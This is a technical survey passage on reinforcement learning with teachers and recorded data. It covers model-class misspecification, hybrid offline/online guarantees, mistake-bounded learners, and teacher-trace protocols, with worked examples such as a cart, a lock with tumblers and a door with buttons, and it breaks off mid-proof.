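The martingale argument can fail when the model class is wrong. Suppose that drag slows the cart by 0.1 times the square of its speed, but the learner's model makes drag proportional to speed. The teacher drives at speed 1, where the drag is 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.1 fits perfectly. The learner's failed tests are at speed 5, where the drag is 2.5 and the best coefficient is 0.5. As test data accumulate, the fitted coefficient moves towards 0.5, at which the model predicts five times the true drag at the teacher's speed. The learner may then undervalue the teacher's policy and never try driving slowly again. The second step of the proof fails because no single θ* predicts best at every speed, so the adversary can choose inputs that favour a bad coefficient.

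Ross and Bagnell (2012) gave a guarantee that holds despite this problem. They first analysed the simple approach of fitting a model once to data from a fixed distribution ν, such as a teacher's states and actions. The result depends on a coverage coefficient, c(π), for each policy π. This is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between the share of time π spends on a pair and that pair's share of the data.

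Suppose a policy spends 60% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data. The coefficient is then at least 30. If the model's error is 0.5 on this pair and zero elsewhere, its average error is only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 on the data, but 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 under the policy, thirty times as much. If the pair never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

Let π̂ be the learner's policy and π′ any policy to compare it with, such as the teacher's. Stated for rewards instead of costs, the guarantee for fixed data is

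V(π̂) ≥ V(π′) − ε_plan − ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)]·L·ε_model,

where ε_plan is the loss from imperfect planning and ε_model is the model's average error on the data. The factor L = γR/(1 − γ)², with R the range of the rewards, converts errors in predictions into errors in value. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight. They regard the term c(π′) as unavoidable, since no learner can hope to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The real trouble is c(π̂). The learner chooses π̂ after fitting the model, and planning favours precisely those regions where the model is too favourable because it has seen little of them. To keep c(π̂) small for every policy the learner might choose, the data would have to be spread evenly over all state-action pairs, and even then the coefficient could be as large as S·A.

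### Half from the teacher, half from the learner

Their remedy is an iterative method based on DAgger, an earlier imitation-learning algorithm that collects data from the learner's own policy. In each round, the learner draws about half of its new transitions from ν and half from running its current policy. It then refits the model to everything collected so far and plans again. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the teacher only at the start, so the teacher's share of the data shrinks with every failed test. Keeping the share at one half prevents the regression from sacrificing accuracy in the teacher's states. The new guarantee is

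V(π̂) ≥ V(π′) − ε_plan − c(π′)·L·(ε_class + ε_regret).

The error ε_class is the smallest average error that any single model in the class achieves on all the data. The term ε_regret is how much worse the learner's successive models did than that model, and it tends to zero over the rounds for any suitable online regression method. The coefficient c(π̂) no longer appears because half of each round's data come from the current policy, so the average error that this policy encounters is at most twice the average error on the mixture. The average error on ν is also at most twice that of the mixture, and c(π′) converts it into a bound for the comparison policy.

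The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. Neither 0.1 nor 0.5 describes the cart's drag at both speeds, so if the data include both, ε_class stays large and the bound is too loose to guarantee a good policy. Ross and Bagnell state that either the method finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits the data and the engineer needs a better class. For the cart, adding the square of the speed as a feature would be enough. Fitting a model once to fixed data does not reveal whether the class is adequate, because the model can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

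For finite environments, they calculate that on the order of S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples are enough, which improves on the bound for R-max by a factor of 1/(ε(1 − γ)²). But the resulting loss is c(π′)·ε, and reducing it to ε takes c(π′)² times as many samples, or 900 times as many when the coefficient is 30. The advantage over optimistic exploration therefore depends on how well the teacher's demonstrations cover the states and actions of a good policy.

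Ross and Bagnell tested the method in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, with a computed controller as the expert. The tasks were to hover in strong random disturbances, with and without a delay in the controls that the model could not represent, and to fly a nose-in funnel. They tried three sources for ν: small random deviations from the desired path, the expert, and the expert with added noise. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the iterative method did well with all three sources. In each hovering task, a model fitted only once did well with just one source. The iterative method eventually produced controllers that hovered better than the expert, whose linear model was poor in the states the disturbances pushed the helicopter into.

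Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of balance from the effect of the amount of expert data. Each method collected 100 transitions per round, so in the hovering task without delay Abbeel and Ng's algorithm received 100 expert transitions in total, while the iterative method received about 2,500 over its 50 rounds. The 2005 theorem also requires plenty of teacher data at the start, whereas 100 transitions amount to five seconds of flight.

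### Combining fixed recordings with new trials

Collecting new data from the teacher in every round takes a lot of effort. In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead used a fixed set of recordings and balanced it with the learner's own data, an idea they credit to Ross and Bagnell. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state by regression on the recordings and all its own trials, without modeling transitions. It then acts greedily on these estimates and repeats the process.

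A small example shows why the trials matter. In state A, going left leads to B, where every action earns 1. Going right leads to C, where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The recordings cover only A and B. A learner trained only on these recordings may go to C and choose the wrong action there, and more recordings of the same kind would never correct it. A pessimistic learner, which assigns low values where data are scarce, would go to B. Hy-Q may make the same mistake as the first learner, but it then observes the zero reward and corrects its estimate.

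Song and colleagues prove that over T rounds, Hy-Q's total shortfall against any policy that the recordings cover grows only as √T times a coverage coefficient. Their coefficient compares prediction errors instead of visits and is never more demanding than the older ones. However, the proof assumes that the learner's function class contains the true values, which is a form of the assumption that Ross and Bagnell had removed. With 100,000 recorded transitions from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, Hy-Q learned almost ten times faster than a method designed to explore that game. When half of the recordings came from random play, behaviour cloning failed completely, but Hy-Q still learned.

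Later work shows how many recordings a greedy learner needs. In *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025), leaving out optimism adds a term to the regret that grows as T/√N for N recorded samples. If N is fixed, this allows a constant loss in every episode, so N must grow in proportion to T to keep the total on the order of √T. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) extends this kind of result to learners that cannot observe the full state. Greedy play has regret on the order of √T with at least c²T recorded runs, where c measures how well the runs cover the best policy. The same method with occasional random actions and no recordings has a bound of T^(3/4). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 1,000 for greedy play and 32,000 for the version with random actions. But with c = 2, the greedy learner needs four million recorded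 runs.

The strongest recent result for an unchanged environment is more general, and it keeps optimism. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, proved that after N₀ recorded runs and N₁ runs of its own, a learner can find a policy whose distance from the best is on the order of

1/√(N₀/C + N₁),

apart from factors that depend on the environment. They also proved a lower bound of the same order. C is a coverage coefficient for the best policy, so 10,000 recordings with C = 4 are worth about 2,500 trials. If the teacher is optimal, C equals 1, and a demonstration is worth one trial.

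The reward lost during learning depends on a different coefficient, which measures how well the recordings cover the inferior policies. An optimistic learner tries whatever the recordings leave uncertain. A faultless teacher demonstrates the best policy but doesn't show that the others are worse, so the learner still has to try them. Recordings of mediocre runs can spare it more of this exploration.

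Giving a learner the conclusions drawn from old data, but not the data, may not help at all. In *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, Li and Zhang (2026) studied a learner that starts with an estimate of every action's value, each within a known margin of the truth. In the worst case, it needs as many trials as a learner that starts without estimates. The result applies when the goal is a policy more accurate than that margin, which is the usual reason for further training.

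All the earlier guarantees for recordings assume that the environment has not changed since the teacher used it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, removed this assumption for finite environments, provided the learner has an upper bound on the change in the transition probabilities. Their learner computes one optimistic estimate from its own trials and another, with an allowance for the change, from all the data. It uses the lower of the two, so it never does much worse than it would without the recordings. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, obtained a similar safeguard for a class of linear models that can describe large or continuous environments.

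Even a small change in the dynamics can make the recordings useless for these guarantees. Wu and colleagues' bound allows the final policy to fall short of the best one by an amount on the order of H²ν, where H is the horizon and ν measures the change, however many recordings there are. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slipped 10% of the time when the teacher drove it and now slip 15% of the time, which makes ν 0.1. With a horizon of ten steps and each step's reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the allowed shortfall is 10, ignoring constant factors, which is the most reward any policy could collect.

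## 2010: demonstrations given when the learner falls short

Abbeel and Ng's learner needs all its demonstrations before its first attempt, so the teacher has to cover everything the learner might get wrong. In 2010, Walsh and colleagues had the learner try first and the teacher demonstrate only after an attempt that fell short. Their learner can also generalise across states, so a few demonstrations can sometimes replace an exponential number of trials.

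### The protocol

Each round consists of one episode and sometimes a trace.

1. The environment provides a start state s₀.
2. The learner acts until the episode ends or reaches a time limit, and observes every transition and reward.
3. If the teacher believes that it has a better policy for this episode, it runs that policy from the same s₀. The learner observes this trace too, including the rewards.

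Once the learner has matched the teacher, the traces become rare or stop. Nobody tells the learner that it has reached this point, and it keeps acting and learning in the same way.

The protocol doesn't specify how the teacher decides whether to give a trace. In Walsh and colleagues' experiments, the teacher judged the learner's actions individually. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the teacher's policy. The teacher gives a trace if, at any step, the Q of the learner's action is more than ε below that of the teacher's own choice. The trace starts from s₀ and shows a good route the teacher already knows, so it may never pass through the state where the learner went wrong. The learner may then find out nothing about how to recover from its error.

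A teacher can also be mistaken about having the better policy. Walsh and colleagues therefore call a trace valid only if

V(π_T) − ε > V(π),

where π_T is the teacher's policy, π is the policy the learner has just followed, and both values are measured from s₀. A learner that has found a better route than the teacher's may still receive traces, but they do not count against it.

The test on single actions is stricter than this definition. Suppose the learner makes an error that lowers its return by 50, in a state it reaches in one run out of a hundred. The teacher will step in on that run, but the error lowers the learner's average return by only 0.5 per episode. With ε set to 1, the trace is not valid, even if the teacher is optimal. Walsh and colleagues say that an optimal teacher gives only valid traces, which is true if the teacher compares whole policies from the start state.

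A learner is PAC-MDP-Trace if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of valid traces it receives in its lifetime stays below a polynomial in the number of actions, the maximum reward, 1/(1 − γ) and the size of the environment's description. The size of the description matters most. A lock with 20 two-position tumblers has about a million settings, but describing how it works takes only about 20 entries. PAC-MDP-Trace compares the learner with the teacher once per episode, whereas PAC-MDP compares it with the best possible policy at every step.

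Taken literally, the definition has a loophole, because a teacher who never demonstrates gives zero valid traces however badly the learner does. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison later described the criterion as a limit on the number of episodes in which the learner does worse than the teacher by more than ε. The two versions agree if the teacher responds to every such episode with a demonstration.

### Predictors with a limited number of mistakes

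The learner plans with one predictor for transitions and one for rewards, and Walsh and colleagues require both to be mistake-bounded. A mistake-bounded predictor must make a prediction for every input, and it then receives the outcome, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of predictions that are off by more than ε must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class of functions being learned. Error is measured against the true function rather than the observed outcome. If the robot's wheels slip 10% of the time, a predicted slip probability of 0.1 is correct even on a step where they slip.

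Any class with a KWIK learner also has a mistake-bounded predictor, which again guesses whenever the KWIK learner answers "I don't know". The predictor passes the outcome to the KWIK learner only after a guess, as the KWIK protocol requires. Apart from the small probability that the KWIK learner itself fails, every mistake is one of these guesses, so the limit of 185 "I don't know" answers for the slipping wheels is also a limit on mistakes. An ordinary mistake-bound learner is already a mistake-bounded predictor, because its setting has no noise and it can see from each outcome whether it was wrong.

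The resulting algorithm, MBP-Agent, follows the best policy in its current model, with no bonus for exploring the unknown. It updates both predictors after each step it takes and from each step of a teacher's trace.

### Explore, exploit or explain

Walsh and colleagues prove that MBP-Agent is PAC-MDP-Trace whenever both transitions and rewards have mistake-bounded predictors. As before, V̂ is a policy's value in the learner's model and V is its real value. Call a state-action pair known if both predictors are currently accurate there. By the Simulation Lemma, if the predictors' tolerances are small enough, a policy that rarely leaves the known pairs has |V̂ − V| ≤ ε/2. If the gap is larger, a real run of the policy has at least some minimum probability p of reaching an unknown pair. If errors on known pairs contribute at most ε/4 to the gap, p is at least ε/(4HR_max). For the corridor with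 ε = 10, this bound is one run in forty.

Every episode falls into one of three cases.

In the first case, explore, the model's estimate of the value of the learner's own policy is off by more than ε/2 (|V̂(π) − V(π)| > ε/2). When the learner runs that policy, it reaches an unknown pair with probability at least p, and there a predictor makes a mistake and receives the true outcome.

In the second case, exploit, the model's estimate of π's value is within ε/2 of the true value, and V(π) ≥ V(π_T) − ε. The learner does about as well as the teacher or better, so any trace it receives is not valid.

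In the third, explain, the model again judges π to within ε/2, but V(π) < V(π_T) − ε. The learner knows what its policy is worth and doesn't know that a better one exists. Since it chose π as the best policy in its model, V̂(π_T) cannot exceed V̂(π), and so

V̂(π_T) ≤ V̂(π) ≤ V(π) + ε/2 < V(π_T) − ε/2.

The model therefore undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/2. The trace is a real run of that policy, so by the Simulation Lemma it reaches an unknown pair with probability at least p.

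The corridor robot that keeps pressing left is in the third case. Its model predicts a return of 10, and it collects 10. A teacher who presses right collects about 57. No policy is worth more than 10 in the robot's model, so the model undervalues the teacher's policy by at least 47. The robot would never discover this from its own episodes, but it learns what pressing right does from the teacher's first trace.

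The predictors can make at most M mistakes in total, and both explore and explain use these up. Walsh and colleagues write that an unknown pair turns up "with high probability", but any fixed minimum probability p is enough. Exhausting the mistakes takes at most M/p explore or explain episodes on average. By a standard bound that Strehl and colleagues also use, it takes at most on the order of (M/p)·ln(1/δ) such episodes with probability 1 − δ. Valid traces can occur only in these episodes, which proves the theorem.

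The third case does not arise in R-max, because its model never undervalues a policy. Abbeel and Ng's initial demonstrations rule it out for the teacher's policy. It does arise in the 2010 protocol, and the teacher gives a demonstration each time.

### Learning from successes

For environments with a modest number of states or with linear dynamics, the theorem gives results comparable to those of 2005, and a learner could handle these environments without a teacher. The new cases come from mistake-bound learning. The simplest is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold for an action to work.

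Suppose a robot's grip action depends on some of five conditions: (1) the cube is within reach, (2) there is a wall on the left, (3) the gripper is open, (4) the battery is full, and (5) the light is on. Only conditions 1 and 3 matter, but the learner starts with all five on its list of necessary conditions. It predicts success only if every condition on the list holds. After a success, it removes any condition that did not hold, and after a failure it changes nothing.

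| Conditions that hold | Prediction | Result | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | Failure | Success | 1, 3, 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | Failure | Failure | 1, 3, 4 |
| 1, 3 | Failure | Success | 1, 3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | Failure | Failure | 1, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | Success | Success | 1, 3 |

The learner makes two mistakes and then has the right list. It never removes a condition that matters, because such a condition holds in every success, so its predictions of success are always correct. Its only mistakes are successes it failed to predict. Each one removes at least one irrelevant condition, so the learner can make at most three mistakes here.

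Failures provide far less information than successes. With 20 conditions, there are 1,048,576 possible lists of the conditions an action requires. If the action succeeds when only ten particular conditions hold, the true list can include only conditions from those ten, which leaves 1,024 possibilities. A failure in the same situation rules out only those 1,024 lists. This is why a KWIK learner may need to answer "I don't know" exponentially many times when learning a conjunction.

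The learner in the table sees successes only because something other than its own plans chose the situations. On its own it would never try to grip, and Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison describe such pessimistic defaults as "catastrophic" for a learner without a teacher. With a teacher, either the error leaves the learner's performance less than ε below the teacher's, or the third case of the proof applies and the trace contains the missing success. The default is therefore harmless only relative to the teacher's performance, and if the teacher never grips anything either, the learner will not discover that it can.

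### A lock with 20 tumblers

A lock with 20 two-position tumblers has 1,048,576 possible settings, and only one opens it. A learner on its own that never repeats a setting needs about 524,000 attempts on average, and trying every setting at ten seconds each takes 121 days. Optimism does not help, because every untried setting looks equally promising. A mistake-bound learner does even worse on its own because it never tries to open the lock, but one trace from the teacher gives it the combination.

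Walsh and colleagues state that a lock with n tumblers needs at most n valid traces, which is 20 here. The learner can need more than one if some tumblers don't matter. After the first trace, its list contains the demonstrated position of every tumbler. Suppose each turn of a tumbler slightly reduces the reward. The learner then turns all 20 to the demonstrated positions, while the teacher turns only those that matter. If the unnecessary turns reduce the reward by more than ε, the teacher gives another trace, in which at least one irrelevant tumbler is in the other position, and the learner removes any such tumbler from its list. The environment is deterministic, so every valid trace is certain to correct something, and p is 1.

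The figures of a million settings and 20 traces apply to different locks. If all 20 tumblers matter, only one setting works, but a single trace is enough. If only ten matter, the learner may need up to 11 traces, but one setting in 1,024 opens the lock, so random attempts would succeed fairly soon. The teacher's exponential advantage is therefore greatest when the learner needs the fewest traces.

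### Actions with uncertain results

Conjunction learning works when there is no noise, but real actions often fail at random. Walsh and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of predictor. One predicts whether an action's conditions hold, and the other, a KWIK learner, predicts the probabilities of the possible results when they do. The combination works if every outcome shows which predictor should learn from it. Suppose a robot tries to put down a block under the right conditions, but the block stays in the gripper one time in five. If the block also stayed in the gripper when a condition was missing, the learner could not tell a random failure from a missing condition. Walsh and colleagues therefore assume that missing conditions produce a separate failure signal.

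They apply this to STRIPS, a language for planning problems that describes an action by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) had already shown that a learner cannot learn general STRIPS actions efficiently from its own experience, but can if a teacher provides solutions on demand. The 2010 result extends this to actions with random effects. If the learner knows the possible effects but neither their probabilities nor the preconditions, it needs at most n traces per action to learn the preconditions, where n is the number of facts that might matter. With four actions and 20 facts, the limit is 80 traces. When the learner's pessimistic preconditions leave it with no plan for reaching the goal, it acts at random until the episode ends, because the protocol gives it no other way to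 request a trace.

A related result covers deterministic environments made up of objects, where an action has several possible effects and no failure signal. In these environments, an observation can fit more than one effect. Suppose a robot normally moves two cells to the right, but only one on an icy floor, and a wall stops it at cell 5. A move from cell 4 to cell 5 fits both effects, but it shows that the robot did not stay where it was. The learner therefore learns, for each effect, the conditions under which it does not occur. Earlier learners without a teacher could handle only conditions of a small fixed size, but this one has no such limit. Walsh and colleagues left open whether the approach extends to random effects.

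### Taxi, blocks and a Lego robot

The first experiment used Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid must pick up a passenger and drop them off at one of four locations. Walsh and colleagues compared MBP-Agent with DOORMAX, an optimistic KWIK-based algorithm from *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008). MBP-Agent reached optimal behaviour in fewer episodes, with 4 to 7 traces in each trial.

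The comparison favours the taught learner somewhat, since each trace gave it additional data. A learner can also master Taxi quickly on its own, so a teacher can save some time but not an exponential amount. Taxi has 500 states, but DOORMAX learns once that a wall blocks the taxi and applies this everywhere. In Diuk and colleagues' own tests, DOORMAX needed 529 steps to find an optimal policy, and only 821 on a larger grid with 7,200 states.

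The second experiment is closer to the theory. In a simulated world with three blocks, each step reduced the total reward by one, and the learner had to discover the preconditions for picking up and putting down blocks. The normal actions worked 80% of the time. The learner also had duplicates of both actions that worked only 20% of the time. The results below are averaged over 30 trials.

| Learner | Result |
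|---|---|
| MBP-Agent, optimal teacher | Learned the preconditions, and to avoid the duplicates, from one trace |
| MBP-Agent, teacher using the duplicates half the time | Learned the preconditions quickly and eventually performed optimally |
| KWIK learner, given the preconditions | Performed much like MBP-Agent with the poorer teacher |
| KWIK learner, not given the preconditions | Needed an enormous amount of exploration |

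With four blocks, the learner needed two traces from the optimal teacher. The two KWIK learners differed only in whether they had to find the preconditions, so the difficulty lay in finding them, as the theory predicts.

The poorer teacher needed an average of two attempts for each successful move, compared with 1.25 with the normal actions alone. MBP-Agent surpassed this teacher because it learned a model from the traces and planned with it, instead of copying the teacher's actions. The optimal teacher never used the duplicates, which probably explains why one of its traces was enough. The learner pessimistically assumed by default that the duplicates did not work, and the trace contained no evidence that they did.

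The third experiment repeated the taxi task with a Lego robot and a human teacher. *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans* (Subramanian and Littman, 2010) describes how the robot drove on a platform about a metre square under an overhead camera and used a gripper to hold the passenger, a Rubik's Cube. In conditions it had not met before, the robot predicted that an action would change nothing. After any episode in which the teacher saw the robot perform poorly, the teacher drove it through the task from a laptop. Training ended once the robot had completed the task twice on its own from random starts.

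| | Conditions | Traces | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour near walls given in advance | 6 | 5 | 159 |
| Behaviour near walls to be learned | 60 | 10 | 516 |

With ten times as many conditions, the learner needed twice as many traces and a little over three times as many steps. In the demonstration that Subramanian and Littman report, one trace was enough.

These are small numbers for a physical robot with imprecise sensors, and they show that a person can carry out the protocol. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's main claim. The robot received the list of conditions in advance and had to learn only the effects and their probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether it could learn long conjunctions. There was also no comparison with a robot that had no teacher. Two successes are a lenient standard, since a robot that succeeds 70% of the time has almost an even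 chance of passing on the first try.

### What the teacher and the environment must provide

The guarantee depends on the teacher noticing when the learner falls short, which is difficult. The test on single actions requires the teacher to know the value of the learner's action, even in states the teacher never visits. A human teacher can usually judge only from the episode, and in a random environment one episode is poor evidence about a policy. In the blocks world, even an optimal learner has a 1 in 125 chance of failing three attempts in a row. Abbeel and Ng dealt with this by averaging many test runs before judging a policy. If a teacher in the 2010 protocol steps in too readily, the bound still holds because it counts only valid traces, but the teacher may do any amount of unnecessary work.

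The teacher also corrects the learner only after the episode, and the theorem, like the earlier guarantees, does not limit the damage that one bad episode can do. Pessimistic defaults do not always prevent such damage. Assuming that an untried action changes nothing is pessimistic when the task is to pick up a cube, but the same assumption makes driving forward look safe when the robot is at the top of a stairwell.

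Resets matter more in the 2010 protocol than in the 2005 algorithm, where each test could begin from any fresh start state. In the 2010 protocol, someone has to restore the particular state from which the learner just started so that the teacher can demonstrate from it. This is easy in a simulator or on a small platform with one cube, but much harder on a busy street.

Finally, the teacher may demonstrate things that the learner could easily have found out itself. After the first trace of the lock, the learner could find out which tumblers matter in 20 attempts by moving one at a time from the demonstrated setting and checking whether the lock still opened. MBP-Agent never experiments in this way, and Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison changed the protocol in 2011 to spare the teacher such demonstrations.

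## 2011: exploring what is learnable alone and leaving the rest to the teacher

A building with 100 rooms and four actions in each has 400 state-action pairs. R-max can learn such an environment without help, and the number of steps on which it acts poorly is polynomial in the environment's size. The 2010 learner, MBP-Agent, may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of state-action pairs, because it acts as well as it can in the part of the building the teacher has shown it and never explores the rest. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison identified this fault in 2011 and changed both the learner and the protocol to fix it.

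A KWIK learner's "I don't know" outputs could have shown MBP-Agent where to explore, but it replaces them all with guesses. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison kept these outputs for whatever the learner can find out efficiently alone, so the teacher has to supply only the rest, such as long lists of preconditions. This requires predictors that can both output "I don't know" and make mistakes.

### Trading mistakes for "I don't know" answers

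In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied how many "I don't know" answers a learner can avoid by risking a few mistakes. The simplest KWIK learner keeps every rule that still fits the data. It predicts when the rules all agree and otherwise answers "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules gives that answer at most N − 1 times.

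Now suppose the learner may make one mistake. It follows the majority if fewer than √N rules disagree, and answers "I don't know" otherwise. With N = 1,048,576 rules, √N is 1,024. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,024 rules, so the learner can give at most 1,024 such answers before its mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,024 rules, so the cautious method then gives fewer than 1,024 more. If k mistakes are allowed, the limit on "I don't know" answers is (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)).

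| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

A learner allowed 20 mistakes can follow the majority of the remaining rules every time, since each mistake then removes at least half of them. The problem resembles a puzzle in which someone drops eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which an egg survives. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg, and a person with an egg to spare can skip many floors at a time.

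This method has to check every remaining rule before each prediction, which takes too long if there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues therefore designed faster methods for particular classes of rules, including disjunctions, which are true when at least one of several conditions is true. Suppose a door opens if the robot presses at least one working button on a panel of 12. The robot can press several at once but doesn't know which ones work. An ordinary mistake-bound learner predicts that the door will open unless it knows that every pressed button is dead. A wrong prediction may reveal only one dead button, so the learner can make 12 mistakes.

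The improved learner answers "I don't know" when the robot presses exactly one undecided button and all the others it presses are dead. The outcome then shows whether that button works. If the robot presses two or more undecided buttons, the learner predicts that the door will open. If the door stays shut, all the pressed buttons are dead, so each mistake rules out at least two undecided buttons. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore answers "I don't know" at most 12 − 2M times.

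A more elaborate version also answers "I don't know" for two undecided buttons and, if the door opens, records that at least one of them works. Each of its mistakes settles at least three buttons.

| Learner, with 12 buttons | Mistakes, at most | "I don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake-bound | 12 | 0 |
| Asks about single buttons | 6 | 12 − 2M |
| Also asks about pairs | 4 | 18 − 3M |
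| KWIK, with a list of all rules | 0 | 4,095 |

If the penalty for an "I don't know" is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, asking about single buttons reduces the worst-case total penalty from 12 to 6. But Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, proved that with n buttons, a learner whose mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n needs more than polynomially many "I don't know" answers. They also gave an efficient method that makes on the order of n·log log n/log n mistakes, with "I don't know" answers growing only slightly faster than n².

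*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defined a quantity that gives the best possible trade-off between mistakes and "I don't know" answers for a deterministic learner, for both finite and infinite classes. Recent work has relaxed the assumption that an adversary chooses every input. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) studied a setting where some inputs come from a fixed but unknown distribution, an adversary inserts the others, and the learner is not penalized for answering "I don't know" on the inserted ones. They proved that a trade-off remains even for very simple classes. Over a million inputs, a learner can be forced into either 31 mistakes or 500 unnecessary "I don't know" answers on average. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026)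 extended the positive results to labels that no rule in the class has to fit. These guarantees do not transfer directly to a reinforcement learner, because answering "I don't know" in an unfamiliar state leads to an experiment or a question, and both have drawbacks.

Sayedi and colleagues assumed that the learner sees the correct answer without noise. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison extended this framework to random outcomes and called the extension KWIK-MBP. With probability at least 1 − δ, a KWIK-MBP predictor answers "I don't know" at most K times and makes at most M mistakes, where K and M are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class. As in 2010, a mistake is a prediction more than ε away from the true expected outcome. The 2010 learner, which combined a conjunction learner for preconditions with a KWIK learner for success rates, fits this definition, and its KWIK part can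 now answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

### The learner announces what it expects

At the start of each episode, the new algorithm has the learner and the teacher do the following.

1. The learner builds its model. It treats every "I don't know" optimistically, as a KWIK learner does when it explores alone, and trusts every other prediction, including those that may be mistakes.
2. It computes the best policy in this model and announces the policy's expected value, U_A, to the teacher.
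3. The teacher compares U_A with the value of its own policy, V_T. It gives a trace if U_A < V_T − ((k − 1)/k)·ε.
4. The learner updates its predictors from the trace, if there is one, and then acts. It updates them again and replans after every step.

The model's values must be within ε/k of the real ones, with k at least 2, wherever the predictors make correct predictions. Suppose the teacher's policy is worth 10, the tolerance ε is 2 and k is 2. The threshold is then 10 − ½·2 = 9. If a learner with an accurate model announces a value of 9, its policy is worth at least 8, which is just within the tolerance. Below 9, the announcement no longer guarantees this, so the teacher steps in.

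| Announced value | Real value | Trace? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | No | The learner tries its plan and discovers an error |
| 9.5 | 8.7 | No | The learner is already close enough to the teacher |
| 6 | 6 | Yes | The trace reveals a better policy |
| 8.5 | 9.2 | Yes | The learner was close enough, but the trace still corrects its model |

The teacher needs only the announced number and the value of its own policy, so it no longer has to judge the learner from an episode. But it must know its policy's value on the same scale as the announced number, which is easy for a program and much harder for a person who has never calculated it.

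The new learner also avoids unnecessary demonstrations for the lock with 20 two-position tumblers, only ten of which matter. A conjunction fails if any one of its conditions is missing, so the method for buttons also works for conjunctions. The learner predicts failure if two or more undecided conditions are missing, and answers "I don't know" if exactly one is. Before any demonstration, it predicts failure for every setting. After one trace shows a setting that opens the lock, it answers "I don't know" about any setting that differs from that one in a single undecided tumbler, and optimistic planning makes it try those settings. After at most 20 attempts, it has identified which tumblers matter, whereas MBP-Agent could need 11 traces.

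### Why the teacher cannot go by performance alone

Suppose the learner announces nothing and the teacher demonstrates whenever the learner does badly. The robot with the 12 buttons presses several that it has not yet ruled out, predicts that the door will open, and fails. It has now ruled those buttons out and would soon find a working one. But the teacher sees only the failure and demonstrates a working combination, which the learner had already predicted would open the door. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison use disjunctions to show how such demonstrations waste the teacher's time. They call the successes useless to the predictor, which is slightly too strong. In Sayedi and colleagues' method, a success after "I don't know" is informative, though the robot could have learned the same thing by pressing the button itself.

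A learner may perform poorly because it is testing an optimistic guess or because it has settled on a poor policy. The announced value distinguishes the two cases. In the table above, only the learner with a real value of 6 needs help, even though the learner with a real value of 3 performs worse.

### Counting the traces

PAC-MDP-Trace, the 2010 criterion, limits the number of valid traces, which the teacher may give after any episode in which the learner's policy is significantly worse than the teacher's. A learner that explores has many such episodes by design, so Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison introduced the teacher interaction (TI) bound, which limits the number of episodes in which the teacher gives a trace. It also requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner takes only polynomially many steps in episodes where the real value of its policy, V_A, is more than ε below the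 value of the teacher's, V_T. This requirement applies both between traces and after the last one.

This fixes a flaw in the earlier criterion, which gave a perfect score to a silent teacher, one who provides no traces. If a learner would need a million attempts to open the lock, a silent teacher does not satisfy the TI criterion, because the number of poor steps is exponential. Any PAC-MDP-Trace bound is also an upper bound on the number of traces needed under the TI criterion, since that many traces already keep the number of poor steps polynomial.

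The number of traces needed depends only on pessimistic mistakes, which are those that make the model undervalue some policy by more than ε/k. For example, predicting that the lock will stay shut at the correct setting is pessimistic. Predicting that a dead button will open the door is not pessimistic if opening the door brings the reward, but it could be if the door led to a stairwell.

The theorem gives the algorithm a TI bound polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and P, the largest number of pessimistic mistakes the predictors can make. The proof refines the explore, exploit or explain lemma of 2010 and must show that every trace is useful and that the learner makes progress without one.

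When the teacher gives a trace, U_A is below the threshold. The learner chose the best policy in its model, so the model's value for the teacher's policy, U_T, cannot be higher than U_A. Therefore

U_T ≤ U_A < V_T − ((k − 1)/k)·ε ≤ V_T − ε/k.

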